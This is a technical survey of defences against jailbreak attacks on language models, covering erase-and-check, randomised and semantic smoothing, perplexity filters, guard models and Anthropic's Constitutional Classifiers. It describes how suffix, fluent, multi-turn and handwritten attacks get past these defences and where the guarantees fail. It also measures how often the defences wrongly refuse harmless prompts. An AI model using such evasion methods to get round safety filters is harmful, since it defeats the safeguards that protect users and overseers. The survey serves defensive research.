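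Nobody can establish that bound by trying every prompt, since a typical vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ different endings of 20 tokens.

### How erase-and-check works

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, showed how to cover all these endings with 21 checks. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless. The simplest version defends against tokens added after a harmful request:

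1. Choose d, the largest number of tokens to delete.
2. Run the filter on the full prompt.
3. Delete the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version. Otherwise, pass the full prompt to the model.

The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. A filter that recognises P as harmful will flag that version, so the defence will reject the prompt whatever the added tokens are.

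The filter checks the request both with and without the added tokens, so getting the full prompt past the filter doesn't help the attacker. The defender does not need to know how many tokens the attacker added or which version is the original.

Some filters give random answers, so the same request may get different labels on different runs. The guarantee then applies to probabilities:

Pr[ the defence rejects P + α ] ≥ Pr[ the filter flags P ] for every ending α of at most d tokens.

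A prompt is rejected if any one of its versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues calculated that a majority vote over the same versions, an approach closer to randomised smoothing, could certify endings at most half as long as the maximum deletion. They could use the stricter rule because they certify only that harmful prompts stay rejected. They think hardly anyone would alter a harmless prompt to get it rejected. That is reasonable for a user's own prompt, but someone who plants text in another person's document might want to cause such a rejection.

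### Tokens added in other places

The same proof works wherever the attacker adds tokens, provided the defence checks every deletion that could undo the change. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere, the defence has to delete every possible block of up to d tokens. If the attacker may scatter tokens throughout the prompt, it has to delete every possible combination. For a received prompt of n tokens, that makes

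1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

versions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The table shows the number of checks for a prompt of 50 tokens, including the added ones.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 5 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 241 | 811 |
| Anywhere | 2,369,936 | about 114 trillion |

The computation required by erase-and-check grows in proportion to d when the adversarial tokens are all at the end of the prompt. It grows exponentially only when they may be scattered through the prompt, so the criticism in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) that the method requires exponential computation applies only to that version. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that required the scattered version, and included it to show that the method could cover one.

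The defence can stop at the first flagged version, so harmless prompts take the longest because every version must be checked. Kumar and colleagues timed the defence using as its filter either Llama 2, a chat model they instructed to classify requests, or DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task. DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster for endings and 40 times faster for single blocks. With scattered deletions of up to two tokens, even DistilBERT averaged 0.32 seconds per prompt, rising to 4.59 seconds for four tokens and 28.11 seconds for six. Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, and longer ones would take more time.

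### Harmless prompts

Every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions are independent. The chance that at least one of 21 checks raises a false alarm is

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%.

With 241 checks, the overall false positive rate is 91%. To keep that rate at 1% over 2,369,936 checks, the filter could make only about four false positives per billion checks.

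Kumar and colleagues measured far lower rates. When the defence deleted up to 30 tokens from the end, it rejected less than 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and less than 2% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT did almost as well when the defence deleted single blocks of tokens, wrongly rejecting two of 120 prompts. Llama 2 got worse faster as the number of checks grew.

The rates are low partly because the shortened versions of a prompt are nearly identical, so a filter that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. The researchers also prepared both filters for fragments by telling Llama 2 to label short or unclear requests "not harmful" and training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. The test was also easy. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, and many were too short for the defence to delete 20 tokens, let alone 30.

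Some false alarms would occur even with a perfect filter. A programmer might ask, "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" Deleting "process in Linux" leaves a request that any filter should flag, so erase-and-check rejects the question. Training the filter to accept the fragment would prevent this, but the guarantee would no longer cover prompts from people who meant the shorter request.

Later tests gave conflicting results on how much this matters. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a set of standard tests, found no substantial increase in refusals of 100 harmless requests under the defences it examined, including erase-and-check. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly followed 541 ordinary instructions. Erase-and-check reduced the rate from 38% to 19% for Vicuna and from 63% to 47% for GPT-3.5. If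 wrongful rejections caused the whole drop and were spread evenly across the instructions, the defence rejected about half of the instructions for Vicuna and a quarter for GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result is a reason to doubt that a rate of 2% or 3% would hold for more varied prompts.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of harmful requests that the defence is guaranteed to reject under every allowed change. For erase-and-check, it is at least the filter's accuracy on the unchanged requests, so testers can measure it without running attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, certified accuracy was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. With DistilBERT, it was 100% on 120 AdvBench requests that the researchers kept out of training.

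A perfect score in 120 trials is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, even for requests of the same kind. DistilBERT was also trained on 400 other AdvBench requests and on harmless examples from a different source, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. If so, it would do worse on harmful requests written in another style.

These figures are the same for every d and for all three kinds of addition. A larger d makes the guarantee cover more attacks, but it also increases computing time and false alarms.

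### Faster versions without a guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three shortcuts, all using DistilBERT, and tested them against a gradient-guided search for endings of up to 20 tokens. With 20-token endings, the search fooled the filter every time when the filter was used on its own.

RandEC checks only a random selection of the shortened versions. By checking 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the filter rate the prompt most harmful. After nine deletions, it detected more than 94% of the attacks in under 0.06 seconds per prompt and wrongly rejected less than 4% of harmless prompts. GradEC uses gradients to choose which tokens to delete, and detected 76% of the attacks after 100 steps.

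None of the shortcuts is certain to check the original request, so the proof no longer applies. RandEC checks any particular shortened version only 30% of the time. Its detection rate was three times as high, presumably because the filter also recognised versions with a few extra or missing tokens. But the search had targeted only the filter's decision on the full prompt. An attacker who found an ending that hid the request in every version except the original request itself would get past RandEC about 70% of the time. The full method would catch that attacker every time, provided the filter recognised the request.

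### What lies outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only added tokens, up to the chosen number. Deleting tokens cannot restore a word that the attacker has replaced, so the guarantee does not cover paraphrases, translations or encoded requests. It does not apply if even one word of the original request is changed, although the filter may still detect the altered request. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for future work.

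In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on prompts its guarantee does not cover. They sent 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, to six open models. On average, 13.33% of the prompts succeeded without the defence and 13.16% with it. The rate with the defence was the same whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. The filter gave the same verdict on every version of a prompt, so deleting text never revealed a request that the filter had missed in the full prompt.

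However, the averages include a fall in success from 56% to 43% on one model and a rise from 0% to 11% on another. Blocking prompts cannot by itself make a model answer more of them, so the rise must have another cause, such as randomness in the responses or errors by the judge. The identical verdicts are therefore better evidence than the small change in the average.

Erase-and-check can still stop some attacks that its proof does not cover. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna from 98% to 6%, or to 12% when the attacker adapted PAIR to the defence. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several strategies, the success rate on Vicuna fell less, from 80% to 37%. This protection depends on how well the filter recognises unfamiliar wording and could disappear against another attack.

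The guarantee also doesn't cover multi-turn attacks, because each message is harmless by itself, so no shortened version contains the harmful request. Pratap and colleagues tested four-turn attacks against a different defence, which monitored the whole conversation, and the attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations. Four of the models had refused all 100 single prompts, but the multi-turn attacks on them succeeded in 5% to 76% of conversations.

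The guarantee also fails for any request the filter misses in its plain form. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of AdvBench. An attacker can get such a request past the filter without disguising it, though the model itself may still refuse.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of gap without searching for prompts. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and recorded the activations that 10,000 toxic texts produced just before each classifier's final step. They drew boxes around these activations and calculated the lowest possible toxicity score inside each box. The score depends on a weighted sum of the activations, so its lowest value is always at a corner that can be found directly. All three classifiers had done well in ordinary tests, but each would label some points in at least one box harmless, whether the researchers used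 one large box or several smaller ones. The calculation cannot turn these points back into text, and some may not correspond to any possible prompt.

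## Guarantees from randomly altering the prompt

Erase-and-check can need trillions of checks, and its guarantee does not cover replaced words. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the same test on many randomly altered copies of a prompt, instead of trying every possible alteration, and bases the decision on how often the test is positive. The guarantees of some versions cover replaced words.

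### Replacing one decision with an average

Let f be a detector, with f(z) = 1 if it flags the text z as harmful and 0 if it does not. The defender replaces f with its average,

g(x) = E[ f(z) ], where z is a randomly altered copy of x,

and rejects the prompt if g(x) reaches a threshold τ. Changing one token can switch f from 1 to 0. The average g moves less, because the original request x and the attacker's version x′ can produce some of the same altered copies.

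The simplest alteration hides each token independently with probability β. Suppose the attacker has replaced d tokens of x. With probability β^d all d positions are hidden, and nothing then distinguishes a copy of x′ from a copy of x. In the remaining cases, the worst possibility is that the detector would flag every copy of x and no copy of x′. Therefore

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

The argument holds for any detector, but the bound weakens quickly with each replaced token. With β = 0.25 and g(x) = 0.95, g(x′) is at least 0.2 after one replacement and at least 0.0125 after two. After three, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

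Smoothing works much better for images, where researchers first used it by adding random noise to every pixel. Chen and colleagues point out that an image classifier can have a large certified radius even if it labels only 60% of the noisy copies correctly. For text, even 90% accuracy may be too low for a useful guarantee. Noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If two texts differ in three places, however, their copies with hidden tokens match only one time in 64 at β = 0.25, and one time in 1,000 at β = 0.1.

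### Voting on the model's responses

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied smoothing to the model's responses instead of a detector's verdicts. They had noticed that the suffixes found by gradient-guided search are fragile. These suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, but randomly changing between 5% and 20% of a suffix's characters usually cut the success rate by at least half. SmoothLLM uses this fragility as follows:

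1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. Have the model respond to every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which responses are jailbreaks.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the safe responses.

Write α for the probability that a single copy gets a safe response. The random changes to each copy are independent, so the probability that the final response is safe is

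P = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, the vote fails only if six or more responses are jailbreaks, since a tie counts as safe. If α is 0.8, the final response is safe 99.4% of the time. If α is 0.4, it is safe only 36.7% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. The break-even point for ten copies is an α of about 0.42. Using 20 copies raises the safe rate to 99.9% when α is 0.8 but lowers it to 24.5% when α is 0.4. The guarantee therefore depends on α staying high against the attack in question.

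α was high against the suffixes. With more than six copies and enough random replacements, their success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies with 10% of the characters replaced reduced it from 98% to 14% on Vicuna, because both responses then had to be jailbreaks for the attack to succeed. The defence was much less effective against PAIR's fluent prompts, only halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. A model can usually still follow a persuasive paragraph with some wrong letters in it.

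The same changes make ordinary questions harder to read. With 20 copies of each question and 5% of the characters altered in each, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Altering more text sometimes raised the measured attack success rate, because the model would reply that the question was a string of unrelated words, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak.

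Each prompt also takes N times as much computation to answer. Robey and colleagues considered this overhead small because the defence needs at most about 20 queries, while the attacker's search needs hundreds of thousands. But the attacker runs that search once and can reuse the suffix, while the provider has to process the extra copies of every message.

### How fragile attacks really are

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is "k-unstable", which means that it works if fewer than k of its characters change and always fails if k or more do. Then α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of s characters, where the defence changes M characters in total, this is

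α = Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k upwards,

apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to pick the same character again.

The guarantee covers only fragile suffixes, whereas the smoothing bound for detectors covers every attack within a set distance. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM has good reason to look for prompts that survive random changes. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Because gradients cannot pass through random character changes, they had to optimise the attack against a smoother substitute for the defence, so it may have failed more because of the substitute than because SmoothLLM is robust.

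Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption itself. They attacked Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B with both gradient-guided suffixes and PAIR, then measured how success declined as more characters changed. It declined roughly exponentially and did not drop to zero at any particular k. For suffixes on Llama 2 with random replacements, their fitted curve was

success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

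That gives 4.4% after six changes and never goes below 1.3%. When the changes formed one continuous block, the curve levelled off at 4.3%.

They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters have changed. The lower bound on α is the earlier sum multiplied by 1 − ε. In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100 and the defence changes 24, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach 95% protection, although the formula gives 99.5% with two copies.

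These high figures depend on treating all suffixes alike. The assumption is about one suffix under many random changes, but the measured curve is an average over many suffixes. If one suffix in 20 still worked after every change and the others never did, the average success rate would still be 5%. Voting would then always fail against the suffixes that worked, however many copies the defender used, and an attacker would keep those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and they caution that the fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or larger models.

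### The knapsack certificate

Chen and colleagues returned to detectors, for which a bound can cover every attack within a given distance. Their method works for any random alteration whose probabilities are known. It starts from the measured value g(x) = p and looks for the detector that would be easiest to attack among all those consistent with that value.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with the best choice of items. Each item is a possible altered text z. Its weight is the probability of getting z from the original request x, and its value is the probability of getting z from the attacker's version x′. The imagined detector flags a selection of items whose total weight is p, and the selection is chosen to make the total value as small as possible. The solution is to sort the items by

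Pr(z from x′) / Pr(z from x)

and take those with the smallest ratios first, including a fraction of the last one if necessary, until the weight reaches p. The total value of the selection is the lowest that g(x′) can be.

When the alteration hides tokens, a copy that leaves any of the d replaced positions visible cannot have come from both versions, so its ratio is 0. These copies have a total weight of 1 − β^d, and all others have a ratio of 1. The worst detector assigns as much of p as it can to the first group, which adds nothing to the total value. The total is therefore the remainder, p − (1 − β^d), which is the bound derived earlier. Chen and colleagues also worked out the groups for an alteration that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same p and a realistic β, this alteration gives a guarantee at least as good as hiding tokens does, though its advantage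 shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

Improving on the result requires knowing more about the detector, because the imagined worst case fits all the measurements. Real detectors presumably behave much less strangely. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring g at several related prompts, which would rule out many of the strangest possibilities but make the optimisation harder to solve.

### Certified radii of about two tokens

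For the experiments, Chen and colleagues turned four language models into detectors by instructing them to label requests safe or unsafe. Detectors handle damaged text poorly, so a separate model first tried to repair each altered copy. The repair step does not affect the proof, which treats it as part of f. The table shows the average certified radius, in replaced tokens, for 50 AdvBench requests.

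| Detector | Random tokens hidden | Random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These radii required a very low threshold of τ = 0.000046, at which the smoothed detector rejects a prompt if it flags more than about one altered copy in 22,000. At a threshold of 0.1, the average radius was zero for both kinds of alteration. The hidden-token bound shows why. Even a detector that flags every copy of the original request is guaranteed to flag only a share β^d of the attacker's copies, which is 1% for two tokens with β = 0.1, as here.

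A threshold this low is feasible for a detector, which can reject a prompt even when flags are rare. It would be useless for certifying the model's own responses, because the same calculation would guarantee only that at least one response in 22,000 is safe.

It also makes the method computationally intensive. Chen and colleagues drew a million copies of each harmful request to estimate g(x), and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors. To catch a prompt exactly at the threshold with 99% probability, a working filter would need to check about 100,000 copies, and a harmless prompt would pass only if none of its copies were flagged. The researchers set the threshold using harmless prompts for which none of 100,000 copies were flagged. They did not test it on a separate set, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic is unknown.

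The other headline figure, 6.41 tokens for the Llama 3 detector, comes from an easier setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. The first ten tokens of the request are fixed, so neither the attacker nor the random alteration can change them. The researchers added padding after the request, and the radius counts replacements anywhere after the tenth token, so it does not mean that the detector withstands any added ending of six tokens.

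A larger radius is not necessarily better in this setting. When β rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the radius grew from 6.41 to 11.47, and at β = 1 it became infinite. At β = 1, every token after the tenth is random, so the detector's decision depends only on the first ten. Later text from an attacker then has no effect, but neither does later text from an honest user that makes the request harmless.

### Why the radius cannot grow much

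A short request often depends on two or three words for its harmful meaning. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal would leave nothing harmful. If an alteration hides all K of them, which happens with probability β^K, an accurate detector should not flag the copy. This means g(x) can be at most 1 − β^K, and putting that into the hidden-token bound gives a guarantee of at most

β^d − β^K,

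which is above zero only when d is smaller than K. The random changes that remove the attacker's tokens also remove the words that make the request recognisable.

Chen and colleagues estimated K for each of the 50 requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is therefore close to the maximum for an accurate detector on these requests. Nobody repeated the estimates independently. One configuration, in which GPT-4o repaired the copies for the Llama 3 detector, exceeded the limit with an average radius of 2.76. GPT-4o could fill in missing harmful words from the context, so the detector could flag requests whose harmful content had been removed. On harmless prompts, this would produce false alarms.

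Longer prompts allow a larger radius. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the radius for Llama 3 with replaced tokens rose from 1.06 to 6.62 at β = 0.25. The estimated limit rose faster, to 14.60. But repetition is an artificial way to lengthen a prompt, and a long natural text may still contain only one phrase that makes it harmful.

### Why attacks seemed to fail against randomised defences

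The certificates give lower bounds on robustness. To set an upper bound, Chen and colleagues ran a white-box search for 20-token suffixes and counted how often the model still refused. They tested four fixed defences on three models. Refusals fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and to 2% in the other. On Llama 3 8B, the same four defences had produced refusals at least 98% of the time against a search that didn't account for them.

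The randomised defences did far better, with refusal rates between 62% and 88%. SmoothLLM was at the low end, while the methods that hide or replace whole tokens reached 80% or more. But these rates are only upper bounds on robustness, and probably very loose ones. The search compares candidate suffixes by how much each lowers the loss, and when the defence alters the prompt differently on every run, random variation hides these small differences. Chen and colleagues report that the search did not settle even within 1,000 steps. The token-level methods may have scored higher than SmoothLLM only because they add more noise.

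Chen and colleagues also found that ending a harmful request with an instruction not to answer made the hidden-token detector label it safe, without any search. This example is not entirely fair, since a request not to be answered is arguably harmless. A handwritten attack that puts worked examples before the request provides stronger evidence. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts with no defence, 30% with hidden tokens and 16% with replaced tokens. The attack is longer than a 20-token suffix, so the result does not strictly contradict the upper bounds, but it shows that randomisation can make a model easier to jailbreak.

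The upper and lower bounds also measure different things. The upper bound, 88%, is the percentage of responses that contain a refusal phrase, while the lower bound, two, is the number of tokens that an attacker can replace without changing a detector's decision. Together, they therefore don't give a range for the true robustness of a randomised defence.

### Smoothing by paraphrase

Scrambling characters and deleting tokens damages harmless prompts as well as attacks. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had the model rewrite the prompt instead, in one of seven ways that include correcting the spelling, summarising, paraphrasing and translating into French. The model answers each rewritten copy, and a majority vote decides whether it should refuse. A small network, trained on examples of jailbreaks and harmless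 instructions, chooses the kind of rewriting for each prompt. It learned to choose summarising more often for jailbreaks, since a summary tends to strip out the fictional framing, and spelling correction more often for harmless prompts, since it changes little.

On Vicuna 13B, this reduced the success rate of ready-made PAIR prompts from 100% to 20%, while the share of ordinary instructions followed correctly fell only from 46.8% to 44.2%. The versions of SmoothLLM in the same test let 46% to 56% of the PAIR prompts succeed and reduced instruction-following to 29.2% or less. The network had an advantage because its training data included PAIR prompts and instructions from the same test collection. When attackers could query the defended model and adapt, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests and another automated attack, AutoDAN, on 42%.

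Paraphrasing also suggested what apparently meaningless suffixes do. Vicuna often paraphrased them as readable instructions, such as to answer in a humorous tone or as computer code. When human evaluators saw a response and two such paraphrases, they correctly identified which paraphrase had led to the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphrase can therefore preserve the attack's meaning. In 17 of 100 cases examined by hand, the paraphrase dropped the suffix altogether.

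Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which Lin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, combines the two approaches. It damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or words, then rewrites the result into normal text. If the model refuses most of the copies, the user gets one of the refusals. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt, which helps preserve quality. The table shows their results for Vicuna 7B, using the versions of both rewriting methods in which a trained network chooses the rewriting. The attack columns give success rates, and the last column gives the share of ordinary instructions followed correctly.

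| Defence | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR, adapted to the defence | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Most of the improvement over SmoothLLM comes from the rewriting, and damaging the text first adds a few points. The running time was 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 seconds with two, and 7.7 seconds with ten.

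Lin and colleagues call the method guaranteed, but their theorem says only that N copies are enough for a probability 1 − ε of refusal if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

As with SmoothLLM, α is the chance that a single copy leads to a refusal, and the theorem does not rule out an attack that lowers it. The condition is also stricter than necessary. For ten copies and a 99% chance of refusal, it requires an α of 0.98, but the exact binomial formula shows that 0.8 is enough.

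No one has a distance-based certificate for either rewriting method. The knapsack calculation requires the probability of every altered copy under both the original prompt and the attacker's version. These probabilities are simple to write down when the alteration hides tokens, but nobody knows how much a language model's paraphrases of two different prompts overlap.

Training the model to cope with simple alterations can reduce the loss of quality they cause. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained a Llama 3 model on prompts with randomly hidden tokens, but never hid the application's own instructions. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that the model kept 94.1% of its performance on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% under character-level smoothing.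 However, their formula for the certified radius gives too large a value. By the hidden-token bound, it guarantees only that some copies of the attacked prompt still get the right verdict, while the defence needs a majority.

### What a radius of two tokens covers

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two tokens in a 15-token request can be replaced in about 260 billion ways. A certified radius of two covers all of these changes but hardly any of the jailbreaks that people use. A translation, a role-play scenario or a PAIR prompt changes nearly every token. The usual suffix attacks leave the request unchanged and add 20 tokens, and the certificate by Chen and colleagues does not cover added or deleted tokens.

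Random deletion can fill that gap. If the attacker adds d tokens and the defence deletes each token with a fixed probability ψ, all the added tokens disappear with probability ψ^d, and what remains is an ordinary altered copy of the original. Hence g(x′) ≥ ψ^d g(x). At a deletion rate of 90%, five added tokens leave at least 59% of the original score. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to deletion rates that vary with the length of the text, and its guarantee also covers deleted and replaced tokens. On one of four text-classification tasks, the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to about five more edits, since each further permitted edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million.

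Huang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and their method is poorly suited to short harmful requests. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and still be classified correctly, and a topic or an opinion tends to show throughout an article. If a 15-token request loses 90% of its tokens, only one or two remain, and no detector could tell from them what the user wanted.

The deeper problem is that the number of changed tokens does not measure how much the meaning has changed. Two replacements can turn a request about breaking into a network into one about logging in to it. A certificate with a radius large enough to include complete rewrites would also include many harmless requests, and the detector would have to reject them all. The radius of two suits the kind of narrow, exactly stated problem that Rando and colleagues want the field to work on. It rules out attacks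 that depend on swapping a word or two, but provides almost no protection against someone who is free to write the whole prompt.

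## Detecting jailbreaks in prompts, responses and activations

A detector is a separate test that flags a prompt, a response or the model's internal state as harmful. When it flags something, the system can refuse, stop the response partway through or pass the request to a weaker model. A certificate that covers two changed tokens gives little protection against an attacker who can write the whole prompt. Detectors come with no such proof, but they can react to any wording.

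### Missed attacks and false alarms

A typical detector gives each input x a score s(x) and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold t. Two rates describe how well it works:

detection rate d = Pr[ s(x) ≥ t ] for harmful inputs,

false positive rate f = Pr[ s(x) ≥ t ] for harmless inputs.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. A developer can reach any detection rate by accepting enough false alarms, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate are informative only together. To improve one without worsening the other, the developer needs a detector whose scores better separate attacks from harmless requests.

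A detector's false positive rate is easier to measure than its detection rate, because ordinary traffic is plentiful and hardly anyone tries to distort the result. Attackers search for harmful inputs that the detector scores low, so the detection rate on known attacks may be far higher than the rate on attacks designed to evade the detector.

Harmful requests are also rare, which makes most alarms false. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful,

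Pr[ harmful, given an alarm ] = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f ).

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half the alarms to be right.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only withholds one answer, one harmless request in a thousand goes unanswered, which a provider may accept. If the provider closes accounts or has staff read every flagged conversation, 99 out of 100 of those closures or reviews are mistakes.

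A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 correct alarms and only ten of the 10,000 false ones. About 91% of the remaining alarms would then be correct. In practice, two detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement is smaller.

### Perplexity filters

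The simplest detectors ignore meaning and look for improbable text. Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023, when automated searches were producing suffixes that looked like gibberish. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a request consists of 20 such tokens, and an attacker adds 20 more with a probability of 1/5,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt jumps to 316, which a filter can easily catch. After a request of 380 ordinary tokens, however, the same suffix raises it only to 26. A filter therefore does better if it scores short stretches of text separately.

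Fluent attacks escape the perplexity filter because their perplexity is similar to that of harmless prompts, so no threshold can separate the two. Attackers can also search for a suffix with low perplexity, as Chen and colleagues did. The filter also flags some harmless prompts, since code, tables and text in less common languages can all have high perplexity.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to label text as harmful or harmless. It can recognise a dangerous request in fluent prose because it responds to what the text is about.

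Guard models can check the prompt, the response or both. Checking the prompt is quick and can stop an attack before the main model writes anything, but the attacker may have disguised the request. The response is often easier to judge because it contains any harmful information the model has given. However, the guard has to check it while the main model is still writing, unless the user is willing to wait for the whole answer.

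Early guard models made many errors on jailbreaks. Llama Guard, for example, missed nearly half of them in Chao and colleagues' test of judges. A developer can retrain such a model on its mistakes, but needs examples of both what to block and what to allow.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, generated these examples from written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use to a novice trying to make a weapon, who needs detailed and correct answers to many questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

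The method has four steps:

1. Write a constitution, which is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Vary these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known kinds of jailbreak, alone or in combination. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
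4. Train classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would tend to flag anything on a related subject.

One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the response. The output classifier gives a new estimate after every token, and the system stops the response as soon as one estimate reaches the threshold. Write p_k for the estimated probability, after k tokens, that the full response is harmful. The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so its behaviour depends on the highest estimate so far,

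m_k = max(p₁, …, p_k).

Training directly on m_k is unstable, because each response then adjusts the classifier only through its highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues instead trained on the mixture

(1 − ω) p_k + ω m_k,

and raised ω from zero to one over the first three-quarters of training. Every token thus contributed at the start, and by the end the training matched how the system would use the classifier.

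### What the 2025 tests showed

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype whose classifiers and main model were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

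Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across several reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let text through after the classifier flagged it.

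Many of the successful attacks exploited the grading, in which a language model scored each answer by how many expected technical points it contained. Participants reworded harmful questions until they were close to innocent ones, or obtained very long answers that scored well because of their length. Such answers would often have been less useful to a real attacker than their scores suggest.

The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For the second system, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. This system covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the augmented training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised the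 share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The added refusals amount to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the estimate is rough. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. A version of the improved classifiers for the broader set of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. People had not spent thousands of hours attacking these improved systems. The 2025 results therefore showed that one system could resist determined people and another could keep false alarms low, but no single system had been shown to do both.

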